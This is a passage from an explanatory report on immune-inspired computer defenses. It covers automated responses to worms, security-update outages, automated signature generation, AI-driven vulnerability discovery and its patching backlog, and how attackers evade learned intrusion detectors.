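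The signal also has to arrive while the program responsible is still active. In Greensmith and Aickelin's test, an average cell lasted about two seconds. If damage appeared a minute after the system call that caused it, the algorithm would attribute the damage to whatever was running by then. Longer-lived cells would allow for more delay, but they would also collect more harmless programs.

The worms in Shafiq and colleagues' test left very different amounts of time for a response. Witty sent 357 probes a second, so it could send more than 10,000 before the first 30-second measurement ended. MyDoom sent about four in 30 seconds, few enough to pass for ordinary browsing.

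## Responding without harming the protected system

A worm as fast as Witty leaves no time for a person to check an alarm, so a defense has to act automatically. But if only 12% of alarms are real, as in the LISYS example, an automatic response is worthwhile only if it prevents more than seven times as much harm in a real attack as it causes in a false alarm.

By 2000, commercial intrusion detectors could kill programs, end connections and block entire networks. Somayaji and Forrest (2000), in *Automated Response Using System-Call Delays*, explain that few organizations could use these responses, because a mistake might cut off a legitimate user. Administrators had to investigate almost every alarm themselves.

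### Slow, block, isolate or delete

| Response | Effect on a real attack | How to undo it | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow a program or its connections | Immediate, but the attack continues | Remove the delay | Usually a short wait |
| Block one action or connection | Immediate, but the attacker may find another way | Allow it and try again | One task fails |
| Isolate a machine | Stops the machine infecting others, but not damage to its own files | Reconnect it | Everyone who relies on the machine loses it |
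| Delete a file | Removes the attack if the defense chose the right file | Restore a backup, if there is one | Lost work, or a machine that won't start |

Stronger responses also need better evidence. A defense can slow a program that is merely suspicious, but it must identify the responsible file before deleting it. The harm from a response can remain after the response is reversed. An administrator can reconnect an isolated machine in seconds, but the business may already have lost orders.

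### Slowing a suspicious program

Somayaji and Forrest's pH extends the Linux operating system. Its name stands for process homeostasis, after the way a body keeps its internal state steady. Somayaji (2007), in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, compares a proportionate immune response to shivering, which gets more violent as the body gets colder. pH was meant to make many small corrections so that an occasional false alarm would do little harm.

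pH monitors every running program, using the pairs of system calls from the 1996 experiment. A call is anomalous if it forms an unfamiliar pair with any of the five calls before it. pH counts the anomalous calls among the program's last 128. If that count, n, is above zero, pH delays every call the program makes by

delay = f × 2^n,

where f is a factor that the administrator sets and the delay is in hundredths of a second. In the tests f was 4, so four recent anomalies delayed each call by 4 × 2^4 = 64 hundredths, or 0.64 seconds. Eight anomalies give a delay of about 10 seconds per call, and 18 give nearly three hours.

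The delay applies even to normal calls and lasts until the last 128 calls contain no anomalies, which takes about 80 seconds after four anomalies close together. If the delays are much longer, other programs stop waiting for a reply, which in effect shuts the slowed program down.

pH can also stop a suspicious program from starting another one. Without this rule an intruder might escape the delays, because pH judges a newly started program by that program's own profile. Somayaji and Forrest tried both responses on three attacks that give an intruder full control of a machine.

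| Attack | Anomalies | Delays only | Ban on starting programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret password built into a remote-login program | 5 | Intruder got in, on a much slower connection | Stopped |
| Overflow of the login program's memory | 4 | Intruder got in, but each call took 0.64 seconds longer | Stopped |
| Linux flaw exploited through sendmail | 47 in one process | Effectively stopped by delays of two hours or more | No effect |

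The ban failed against the third attack because sendmail never started a program for the intruder. Instead, it created a privileged copy of the command shell that the intruder could run later. Each response therefore covered a case that the other missed.

Somayaji and Forrest also ran pH on their own computers. With delays switched off, monitoring made a large compilation job take 4% longer and had almost no effect on a video game. Programs with narrow jobs, such as sendmail, settled into a stable profile within a day or two. The web browser and text editor behaved so variably that pH tended never to complete their profiles. As a result, it never delayed these programs and could not protect them.

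The worst false alarms came from programs that make many repetitive calls. pH ends training based on the number of calls, not the time elapsed, so it could finish training on a desktop clock before the user had moved a window, then slow the clock when the user did. That was only a nuisance, but a delay is more serious when other programs depend on the one being slowed. pH also slowed the program that controls the display, which could freeze the user's whole session. Starting and stopping the display program a few times during training prevented most of these problems.

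pH can correct some of its mistakes. Once a program has produced a set number of anomalies, pH accepts its new behaviour as normal. Somayaji and Forrest recommend a limit below 10 on a new installation, when most anomalies are harmless, and at least 20 later, so that pH does not learn an attack. They also warn that an attacker could turn pH against its owner by provoking unusual but harmless behaviour in a program, which pH would then slow down.

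### Limiting connections to new machines

The virus throttle, developed at Hewlett-Packard's laboratories in Bristol, also responds with delays but doesn't have to learn a profile. Williamson observed in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to contact as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can. A normal machine makes fewer connections, mostly to machines it contacted recently.

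Twycross and Williamson's *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* describes a version that remembers five recently contacted addresses. Connections to those five go through immediately. Any other request joins a queue, and once a second the throttle releases the request at the front, along with any others for the same address. That address then replaces the oldest of the five. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the throttle blocks all further connections, because ordinary users rarely had more than a few requests waiting.

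A worm that tries 20 new addresses a second adds 20 requests to the queue each second while the throttle removes one, so the queue should fill in a little over five seconds. In the test, the queue filled in 5.44 seconds, and five connections got out. The throttle stopped Nimda, a real worm that made well over 100 attempts a second, in a quarter of a second, after one connection. A version for another type of traffic stopped SQL Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before any connections got out.

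The throttle stops an infected machine from infecting others but does not protect the machine itself from infection, so the benefit depends on how many machines have it. Twycross and Williamson released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines and repeated each test ten times.

| Machines with the throttle | Spread of Nimda | Worm traffic, compared with no throttles |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 infected in just over 20 minutes | 100% |
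| 25% | Little different | About 75% |
| 50% | Little different | Less than half |
| 75% | About half infected in 20 minutes, and not all after 70 | About 10% |
| All | None | None |

When half the machines were throttled, the other half could still scan at full speed, which was enough to infect all of them. Owners therefore have a weak incentive to install the throttle, since it mainly protects other people's machines.

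The evidence on how the throttle affects users is encouraging but limited. Researchers who used the throttle on their own machines reported no problems, and early results from a larger trial were similar. When Twycross and Williamson ran recorded company traffic through a simulated throttle, most of it passed without delay and none of it looked like a worm, but they gave no figures for how often users had to wait. A machine that legitimately contacts many others, such as a mail server or an administrator's scanner, would probably need a different limit. A present-day web browser might too, because one page can load material from dozens of servers.

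A worm as slow as MyDoom can avoid the throttle because it stays well under the limit of one new address a second. Keeping to that limit would still slow most worms considerably. Slammer infected roughly 75,000 machines out of about 4.3 billion possible addresses. If a similar worm tried one random address a second, each infected machine would make 86,400 attempts a day and find about 1.5 victims. The outbreak would take a week or more, compared with half an hour for Slammer. Williamson also argued for throttling as a way to contain a virus until a signature is ready.

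That calculation assumes the worm picks addresses at random. If it started with a list of vulnerable machines, almost every connection could infect one, and the number of infections could in principle double every second without any machine exceeding the limit.

Somayaji considered the throttle less adaptive than pH but easier to predict and understand. By 2007 HP was selling the throttle in some of its routers, but no commercial intrusion detection or prevention product delayed programs the way pH did.

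### Matching the response to the outbreak

pH and the throttle act on what one machine can observe. Kim, Wilson and colleagues, in *Cooperative Automated worm Response and Detection ImmuNe ALgorithm (CARDINAL)*, proposed that machines should also take account of what is happening to their neighbours. They were worried about false alarms, since disconnecting two machines by mistake could do as much harm as the worm.

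In CARDINAL, each machine rates how severe an attack is and how certain the evidence for it is. If the attack is severe and the evidence is certain, the machine responds strongly, for example by blocking ports or deleting emails. For a less severe attack, it only keeps a record or limits the rate of connections, regardless of certainty, because a mistaken response would do little harm. Uncertain evidence of a severe attack does not trigger a response by itself, but it strengthens the response if firmer evidence of the same attack appears.

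The machine also sets the number of other machines to involve, which Kim and colleagues call the number of peers polled. It picks these peers at random from the machines that the worm could reach directly. It involves more peers if the infection is growing at least as fast as the number of peers involved, and fewer otherwise. For example, if the number of machines responding to the worm rises from 10 to 30 while the number of peers rises from 20 to 30, the worm is growing faster, so CARDINAL involves more peers.

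A machine that receives a warning of an attack but finds no sign of it locally passes the warning to fewer other machines. An isolated false alarm should therefore die out. The machine also lowers its threshold for that attack so it can respond quickly if the worm arrives.

This safeguard would work poorly if the false alarms had a common cause. If a legitimate update makes thousands of machines behave oddly at once, each machine will find local evidence that seems to confirm its neighbours' warnings. CARDINAL also estimates the worm's growth from the number of responses, so many mistaken responses would look like a spreading infection.

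Nobody had tested whether this would happen. Kim and colleagues presented CARDINAL as a blueprint and were still building a simulation. To keep the design simple, they also assumed that every copy of a worm looks the same. They later proposed a successor that would allow or block particular system calls depending on how severe and how certain an attack was, but they reported in their review of the field that it had not been tested on real intrusions either.

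### When protection causes the outage

Antivirus software can damage the system it protects by attacking a legitimate file, much like an autoimmune reaction. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified svchost.exe as a virus. Windows XP needs this file to run many of its basic services. When the software removed or quarantined it, computers restarted repeatedly or lost their network connections. Many could not download the corrected update, so people had to repair them by hand.

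On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a defective update to its security software's detection data, which crashed the machines that loaded it. The software had not mistaken anything for an attack. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update relied on 21 input values, but the program that interpreted it received only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and Windows crashed. Earlier updates had accepted any value in that position, so the program had never needed to read it.

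Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organizations. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software were back online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024).

CrowdStrike updated the program itself cautiously. The Stack reported that new versions went first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters, and that customers could choose which machines received them. Detection data skipped these stages. An automatic checker examined it, but a bug let the faulty file through. The company had treated data as less dangerous than code, although bad data could crash the code that read it.

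Hurrying to fix security flaws can cause similar damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) describes a series of failures in November 2026 at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency, among others. AI tools had been finding security flaws quickly, and organizations were racing to install fixes before attackers could exploit the flaws.

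Officials tied only the NSA's outage directly to this rush. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after the resulting patches. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the agency's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

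The government and the companies denied that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft also denied that AI or AI agents had caused its outage and blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer.

### Limiting the damage from mistakes

The most obvious precaution is to release an update in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its update to 1% of the affected machines first and waited to see whether they kept running, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Even a short wait would have helped, because the fault appeared as soon as a machine loaded the file. Staging works less well against faults that take longer to appear, such as the defect in Microsoft's network fix.

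Waiting also leaves the remaining machines exposed. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to analyze patches and find the flaws they repair, so releasing a patch to some machines may help attackers break into the rest. The length of each stage should therefore depend on the threat. A few days may be reasonable for a flaw that nobody is exploiting, but a remedy for a fast worm may have to go through its stages in minutes.

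Rollback has to work on a machine that can't start or reach the network. The McAfee and CrowdStrike failures were expensive to repair partly because the broken machines could not simply download a correction. A safer design keeps the last working version on the machine and returns to it automatically after a failed start. A defense should also quarantine suspicious files instead of deleting them, so that they can be restored without a download. Quarantining a file that Windows needs all the time, such as svchost.exe, can still disable the machine, so the defense should require separate confirmation before it acts on a core system file.

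Organizations can also limit how much a defense does at once. A company with 10,000 machines might let it isolate 50 in an hour, but require a person's approval for more. This would limit the damage if the defense wrongly flagged every machine. But a fast worm would also reach the limit, so the defense should then switch to a milder response on the remaining machines, such as throttling their connections, instead of doing nothing.

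For most alarms, it makes sense to start by slowing the program, which gives the defense time to collect more evidence. Somayaji and Forrest suggested using that time for analysis that would take too much computation to run on every program. They also suggested killing any program that pH had delayed for more than about 30 minutes. This would stop a patient intruder, but after a false alarm it would turn a reversible delay into lost work, so the defense should look for a second sign of attack first. Starting with a delay is riskier against an intruder who is copying secrets or destroying files, because even a slowed program can do permanent damage. In those cases it may be better to block the particular file access or outgoing connection immediately and leave the rest of the program running.

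## Producing a remedy and distributing it in time

Slowing a worm or isolating an infected machine only delays the worm's spread. Someone still has to work out how to recognise and remove the worm, then get that information to other machines before the worm reaches them. IBM's immune system for computers was an early attempt to automate both steps. Kephart, Sorkin and Swimmer (1997) wrote in *An immune system for cyberspace* that it could derive and deploy a remedy for an unknown virus within minutes.

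### From a suspicious file to an update

The process started on a customer's machine, where IBM's antivirus program stored a fingerprint of each program file, including its size and several checksums, in less than 100 bytes. If a file later changed and the scanner found no known virus in it, the antivirus program tried to rebuild the original from the changed version. This often works on an infected file because most viruses leave the host program able to run so that nobody notices the infection.

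Suppose a 1,000-byte program has grown to 1,300 bytes. The antivirus program leaves out a block of 300 bytes, trying each possible position in turn, and calculates a checksum of what remains. If one of these checksums matches the one stored for the original program, something, almost certainly a virus, has inserted 300 bytes into an otherwise unchanged program.

Checking whether the original program can be recovered from a changed file is a good way to address Kephart's worry about legitimate updates, because an update usually rewrites too much of a program for this to work. IBM reported that the method caught over 99% of laboratory infections by viruses that don't overwrite their host, and that it knew of no confirmed false alarm in three years of use. But the method needs a fingerprint from before the infection. For files without one, IBM used a classifier that looked for about 1,000 short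 byte patterns typical of viruses. In early tests, it caught about 85% of viruses it had not trained on. Detection was weakest for macro viruses, which hide in documents, at about 65% in 1997.

The antivirus program sent an encrypted copy of the suspicious file to the company's administrator, who could check it for confidential material before passing it to IBM's laboratory. The laboratory first compared the file with known viruses, since the customer's signatures might be out of date. If nothing matched, it tried to get the virus to copy itself.

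The laboratory ran the file on a simulated computer containing several dozen decoy programs to see whether it would infect them. Some viruses infect a program only when something opens or copies it, so the laboratory opened and copied each decoy. It also put decoys in the directories where viruses usually look for programs to infect. If no decoy was infected, the laboratory could change the date or the version of the operating system and try again.

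An infected decoy is strong evidence that the sample is a virus, because harmless programs rarely copy themselves into others. The laboratory compared each infected decoy with a clean version to see what the virus had added and whether it had moved any of the original code. It used this information to derive a way to repair infected files.

### Choosing a signature

To find a signature, the laboratory compared the infected decoys and kept only the bytes common to all of them. It then discarded any bytes the simulated processor had not executed, because data such as dates and messages vary more between copies than code does. The remaining code could still contain many possible signatures of 16 to 24 bytes. Some would also occur in legitimate software, since viruses open and write files with much the same instructions as other programs.

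Searching a collection of clean software for each candidate would eliminate the worst ones but would not rank the others. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 16-byte sequences, so most candidates would never occur in the collection, even if they closely resembled ordinary code. IBM's program therefore divided each candidate into overlapping five-byte pieces, counted how often each piece occurred in clean software, and combined the counts to estimate how likely the whole candidate was to occur there.

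As a simplified example with two-byte pieces, suppose the candidate is ABC and that, in clean software, AB occurs at one position in 1,000, BC at one in 2,000, and B at one in 100. The chance that C follows a B is then (1/2,000)/(1/100), or 1 in 20, so ABC should occur at about one position in 20,000. The program made an estimate of this kind for every candidate and chose the rarest.

Kephart conceded that the estimates were poor as probabilities, because instructions in real code depend on one another over more than a few bytes. But they ranked the candidates roughly correctly, which is enough for choosing one. The laboratory then tested the signature on every sample of the virus and on about 20,000 clean programs, and tested the repair on the infected decoys. IBM thought its program chose better signatures than human experts typically did, judging from its product's low false-alarm rate.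 The test on clean programs could not cover software missing from the collection, such as a customer's in-house program, so a bad update could still cause the kind of damage McAfee's did in 2010.

### From IBM's laboratory to Norton AntiVirus

Kephart's 1994 design also let machines warn one another directly. An infected machine would send its neighbours a "kill signal" containing the virus's signature and repair instructions. A neighbour that found the same infection would pass the signal on, while an uninfected one would just store the information. The signals would follow the virus's path and die out where it had not spread. In IBM's theoretical models, this worked very well, especially in sparsely connected networks, but Kephart recognised that a false alarm or a malicious user could start a wave of mistaken signals.

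The commercial version relied on a central laboratory instead. Symantec announced in May 1999 that it had licensed the technology, according to Bussa's *The Future of Fighting Viruses*. A month later, its program manager still described the Digital Immune System as "a vision for a family of products, not a product itself" (ESJ's *Symantec Unveils Digital Immune System Strategy* (1999)). The first product to include the system, a version of Norton AntiVirus for companies, went on sale in October 2000.

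The hardest engineering problem was the number of requests. MIT Technology Review's *Automated Virus Busters* (2000) reports that an epidemic could increase the number of samples arriving at an antivirus company as much as a thousandfold. IBM put gateways between customers and the laboratory. A gateway compared each new file with those already analysed and, if it found a match, returned the existing answer immediately. If the laboratory was still working on the same file, the gateway acknowledged the request and sent the remedy when it was ready. When automatic analysis failed, a person took over.

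In 1997 IBM said its laboratory usually took less than two minutes to analyse a file virus and about five for a macro virus. According to a later IBM brochure, the whole process, from finding a new virus to offering a cure worldwide, "generally takes minutes". Symantec was more cautious, and in 1999 its goal was a cure within hours and eventually minutes, according to ESJ's *IBM, Symantec Team Automates Anti-Virus Efforts* (1999). MIT Technology Review reported that Symantec's staff had needed six hours to produce a cure for Melissa, a virus that spread by email in March 1999, while IBM's system could do it in 40 minutes. The 40-minute figure was presumably IBM's own, since the magazine describes no independent test.

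Outsiders measured much longer delays, but for a different service. AV-Test, a German testing group, timed 23 antivirus products during four outbreaks in early 2004, from the first sighting of each virus worldwide to a working public update. In the averages published by Datamation, Kaspersky was fastest at 6 hours 51 minutes, and Symantec was second slowest at 27 hours 10 minutes. If a product recognised a virus without an update, that outbreak counted as a zero delay, which lowered the product's average.

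Symantec's schedule probably explains much of its delay. *Why Is Symantec So Slow with Updates?* (Seltzer, 2005) reports that the company released public updates only once a week unless an outbreak was serious. Customers of the Digital Immune System may have received remedies sooner, so AV-Test's figures don't measure the automated laboratory's speed. They do suggest that fast analysis helps most customers very little if they must wait for the next scheduled release to get the remedy.

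### Racing against a doubling infection

If infections double every hour, a six-hour delay multiplies them by 64. If they double every ten minutes, the same delay allows 36 doublings, which would multiply them by about 69 billion. That is 16 times the number of addresses in the Internet's original numbering system. A real outbreak levels off long before this because it runs out of vulnerable machines.

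| Delay before the remedy arrives | Growth if infections double every hour | Every ten minutes | Every 8.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 hours 10 minutes | 150 million times | More than any network could hold | More than any network could hold |
| 6 hours | 64 times | 69 billion times | More than any network could hold |
| 40 minutes | 1.6 times | 16 times | More than any network could hold |
| 2 minutes | 1.02 times | 1.15 times | 18,000 times |

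The last column gives Slammer's speed in its first minute, on January 25, 2003. Slammer fit into a single packet and exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. An infected machine sent copies as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, one infected machine would become 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Slammer took somewhat longer because its own traffic clogged the network, but it reached about 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

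IBM's laboratory could not have stopped the Slammer worm, because even a two-minute analysis would have come too late. The decoy programs would not have captured it either, since it stayed in memory and never infected a file. Six months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw Slammer exploited, but many administrators had not installed it.

Slowing the worm helps as much as speeding up the remedy. If every machine had a virus throttle and each infected machine spread the worm to 1.5 others a day, as in the earlier calculation for a worm like Slammer, infections would double about every 11 hours. A six-hour delay in the remedy would increase infections by less than half.

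### Signatures from network traffic

By the time of Slammer, researchers were trying to make signatures directly from network traffic, without waiting for a sample to reach a laboratory. A worm that always sends the same code can be recognised because the same string of bytes travels from many senders to many receivers. A popular web page also reaches many receivers, but usually from only a few senders. A sensor on a busy link can count how often each string occurs and how many different addresses send and receive it. When all these counts pass a threshold, the string becomes a signature and the network starts to block it, a process that can take seconds.

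Spam and file sharing can produce the same pattern, so these sensors need lists of exceptions. A worm can also disguise itself by changing most of its bytes in every copy. It usually can't change all of them, because the message must still follow the format that the vulnerable program expects, and often must contain a particular value that redirects the program to the attacker's code. Each of these fixed strings may be too short or too common to be a good signature by itself, so later generators combined several. If three strings each occur in 1% of normal messages, independently of one another, all three occur in only one normal message in a million.

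All these methods learn from traffic that an attacker can create. Suppose every early copy of a worm contains three useless strings along with the one it needs. A generator that looks for what the copies have in common will produce a signature that requires all four. The attacker then removes one useless string from later copies, and the signature no longer matches them.

An attacker can also send fake attacks that lack the necessary string. The generator's samples may then have no strings in common except those also found in normal traffic. Or the attacker can send a harmless string, such as part of an ordinary web request, from many addresses at once so that the defense blocks legitimate users.

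Checking each signature against clean traffic helps against this last trick, but only if no one has tampered with that traffic. If the sensor collects it from the live network, an attacker can put the worm's essential string into innocent-looking messages weeks in advance, and the generator will then reject the correct signature as too common. IBM's collection of clean software was harder to corrupt because IBM chose what went into it.

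Antivirus companies can mislead one another too. In 2010 Kaspersky made 20 harmless files and reported ten as malicious on a scanning service the industry shares. Within ten days, products from as many as 14 other companies were flagging those ten files. The companies had apparently copied Kaspersky's verdict without checking whether the files were harmful.

### Alerts that each recipient can check

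Vigilante, which researchers at Microsoft and the University of Cambridge presented in 2005, removes the need to trust whoever sends a warning. A few machines act as detectors, running ordinary server software with a monitor that marks all data from the network as untrusted and tracks it through the program's memory. If the program is about to execute untrusted data or use it to choose the next instruction, the monitor stops the program and creates an alert.

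The alert names the vulnerable program, includes the messages that led to the attack, and marks the bytes in those messages that would have taken control. A machine that receives the alert loads its own copy of the program in an isolated environment and replaces the marked bytes with the address of a harmless test routine. It then feeds the messages to the program. If the test routine runs, this proves that such messages can take over the machine's own software. Otherwise, the machine discards the alert.

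After a successful check, the machine traces which features of the messages led the program to the flaw and builds a filter that blocks messages with those features. The filter can stop variants of the worm that change other bytes, because it is based on the flaw rather than on one copy of the worm.

This deals with the main danger of the kill signal, because a false alert about a harmless message fails the check no matter how many machines send the alert. An attacker could still waste the recipients' time by sending many false alerts, but each check takes only a fraction of a second.

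The monitoring slows a program down greatly, so only a small share of machines can be detectors, and the worm has to hit one before anyone can send an alert. If one vulnerable machine in 1,000 is a detector and the worm picks its targets at random, it will infect about 1,000 machines before it hits a detector. For Slammer, that would take ten doublings, or 85 seconds. Vigilante could produce an alert for Slammer in well under a second. If the alert then took 17 seconds to reach and protect everyone else, the number of infected machines would double twice more, to about 4,000, or 5% of the 75,000.

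Vigilante's proof works only for attacks that take control of a program through a flaw in it. It can't confirm that an email attachment is dangerous if the virus relies on a person to open it, and it doesn't work against a worm that guesses passwords. It also requires the program to behave the same way when the recipient replays the messages, which designers of vaccines for AI agents can't assume.

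### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

A filter protects a program while its flaw remains, but the lasting remedy is to repair the flaw. In 2026, AI models were finding flaws much faster than people repaired them. In April, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing to give selected organizations access to its strongest models for finding flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source maintainers and records them in a public ledger.

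Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes an analysis of that ledger by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. On November 2, the ledger marked 217 flaws as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. For the same date, Anthropic's dashboard (2026) shows 629 patched out of 5,087 reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 629 include every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure therefore seems a better measure of repairs, though Anthropic cautions that users may not have installed the fixes. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) still gave the same two totals.

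A mailing-list message archived by Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures from May, which makes it possible to see how the backlog grew.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not yet patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, the number of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and the number of patches by about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. They could clear it sooner, since patches lag behind reports and maintainers will decide some flaws are not worth fixing.

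The delay begins before a report reaches a maintainer. Anthropic's models had found 37,966 possible flaws by November, but the outside firms that check them had reviewed only 6,376. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". In October it therefore introduced a service that lets open-source projects request scans and sort through the results themselves (Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026)). By then, it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for them.

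This shifts the checking to maintainers, who may have little time for it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing. Of the 34 he had gone through by early November, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low severity. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says the other nine still awaited assessment.

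Curl's experience looks very different from Anthropic's statement that 94.2% of reviewed findings were real. But that percentage covers only findings the outside firms had reviewed, and it includes bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Curl is also a single project and may be unrepresentative. Neither Anthropic nor VulnCheck is neutral, since Anthropic sells the models and, as Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

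So far attackers have made little use of these flaws. VulnCheck counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. The risk is that other people's AI models will find the unpatched flaws. VulnCheck treats a sharp rise in duplicate entries in the ledger as a sign that this is already happening, but that appears to be a misreading, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

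However, Anthropic does expect others to rediscover the flaws. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, gives this as the reason Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline in 2027. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before Anthropic publishes a flaw's details from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, and it may push maintainers to act sooner. But at the average pace since May, maintainers would patch only about 100 of the reported flaws in 30 days. If that pace doesn't improve, many flaws will become public before maintainers fix them.

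Vigilante's approach could shorten part of this process. If every report included a demonstration that ran automatically on the maintainer's own copy of the software, a program could reject reports whose demonstrations failed before anyone read them. The maintainer would still have to judge whether the flaw mattered in practice, write a repair and make sure it broke nothing else.

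## Withstanding an attacker who studies the defense

Most of the attacks in the tests so far came from people who knew nothing about the defense. Nimda's author was not trying to get past a virus throttle, and the intruders who probed the University of New Mexico's network were not trying to avoid LISYS. Once a defense becomes common, attackers start to plan for it. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, found an example in an attack script they had picked more or less at random. The script always tried to escape from a weak form of confinement available on Unix, and many other scripts contained the same steps.

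An adaptive attacker studies a defense and changes the attack to evade it. Defenses that learn what is normal are vulnerable because the attacker can imitate normal behaviour, stay below the alarm threshold, or gradually train the defense to accept the attack.

### A virus made from pieces of self

The New Mexico group recognised the danger of imitation from the start. In 1994, Forrest and colleagues pointed out that their file checker would miss a virus assembled from pieces of the protected file. To counter this, they proposed cutting the file into pieces of a different length on each machine.

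Suppose the file is 1011011100110000 and a virus writer joins two of its four-bit pieces to make 00111011. A machine that works with four-bit pieces finds only 0011 and 1011, which both belong to self. A machine that works with eight-bit pieces has only 10110111 and 00110000 as self, so 00111011 is new and a detector could match it. Forrest and colleagues compared this difference between machines to the variation in MHC molecules between people.

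Giving each machine its own random detectors works well against an ordinary virus, but not against one made from pieces of self. The chance that every machine misses an ordinary virus shrinks with each machine added. In the Timid test, two detectors missed 27% of infections, so five machines with two independent detectors each would all miss only about one infection in 700 (0.27^5). A virus made from pieces of self falls into a hole, and if every machine cuts up the file in the same way, no detector on any of them can match it, so adding machines doesn't help.

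The 1994 paper also warned that any nonrandom method of making detectors would probably leave regularities for an attacker to exploit. The later method of choosing detectors that overlap as little as possible could have this weakness if an attacker with a copy of the file could run the same program and get the same detectors.

### Slow attacks and gradual retraining

Hofmeyr and Forrest pointed out two ways around LISYS's ten-match rule. An attacker can make unfamiliar connections so rarely that a detector's count, which falls by about one a day, never builds up, or can finish the attack in fewer than ten connections. Spreading out the connections takes more skill and patience the rarer they are. An organization that can tolerate more false alarms can avoid much of the problem by lowering the threshold.

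To stay below the threshold, a worm must spread much more slowly. Suppose each copy makes one unfamiliar connection every two days, which by itself would rarely bring a detector close to ten matches. If the worm picks addresses at random, and vulnerable machines are as scarce as they were for Slammer, each copy will take about 300 years to find a victim. But a worm that starts with a list of vulnerable machines could still double every two days and reach 75,000 machines in about a month. The threshold is even less of an obstacle to an intruder who wants one particular machine and needs only a few connections.

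pH has a similar weakness, because it counts only the anomalies among a program's last 128 calls. The attack through sendmail ran into long delays because it produced 47 anomalies close together. If the attacker could have added about 6,000 normal calls, so that only one anomaly fell within any 128 calls, each call would have taken just 0.08 seconds longer and the whole attack about eight minutes. Such even spacing may be impossible, since one foreign call can make the next five calls anomalous too.

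An attacker can also use repetition to change what a defense has learned. Hofmeyr and Forrest recognised that LISYS will tolerate a foreign connection that is always present, because every new detector that matches it fails its trial. With their settings, even a connection that occurs only every two days is frequent enough to delete new detectors during their four-day trial, yet too rare to activate most mature ones. Since mature detectors last 14 days on average, only about 5% of those that matched the connection at the start would remain after six weeks. The attacker could then use the connection much more heavily at little risk.

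Hofmeyr and Forrest limited detectors' lifespans so that gaps in coverage would keep moving, but in this case the turnover creates a gap. One precaution is to save a copy of what the defense has learned and compare it with the current version every few months. Gradual retraining should show up even if no single day looked unusual, but every legitimate change will too, so someone has to tell the two apart.

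### Disguising an attack as normal behaviour

Wagner and Soto studied how well an attack could imitate a normal program. They tested pH, mainly because it was the only working system of its kind whose source code they could get. They assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, since the code of any popular product is likely to leak. They also assumed that the attacker can take over a program without making any system calls, which is often true. The detector then has to catch what the attacker does after taking over.

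Wagner and Soto trained pH on an FTP server during two days of large downloads and confirmed that it detected a standard attack. Then they wrote a program to search for a version of the attack that pH would accept. The program had many versions to try, because an attacker can make nearly any system call have no useful effect and insert it as padding. The search still failed at first, because three of the attack's calls always caused a mismatch. Wagner and Soto therefore changed the attack to create a secret account instead of opening an interactive session for the intruder. After a few hours they had a sequence of calls that did this and produced no mismatches, so lowering the alarm threshold would not help against it.

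Wagner and Soto's result is good evidence that an attacker can disguise an attack, but it gives little indication of how often that would work in practice. They checked the sequence against the learned profile but never built it into a working attack or ran it on a protected machine. They tried one attack on one program and did not measure how well an attacker could predict another machine's profile.

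In their 2008 retrospective, Forrest and colleagues listed several practical obstacles to disguising an attack. The attacker has to inject code into the program, and some flaws leave room for only a little. Wagner and Soto's sequence needed 128 padding calls to hide the eight that carried out the attack. Breaking in may also produce anomalies before the disguise begins. Profiles also differ between sites, as the recordings of lpr had shown.

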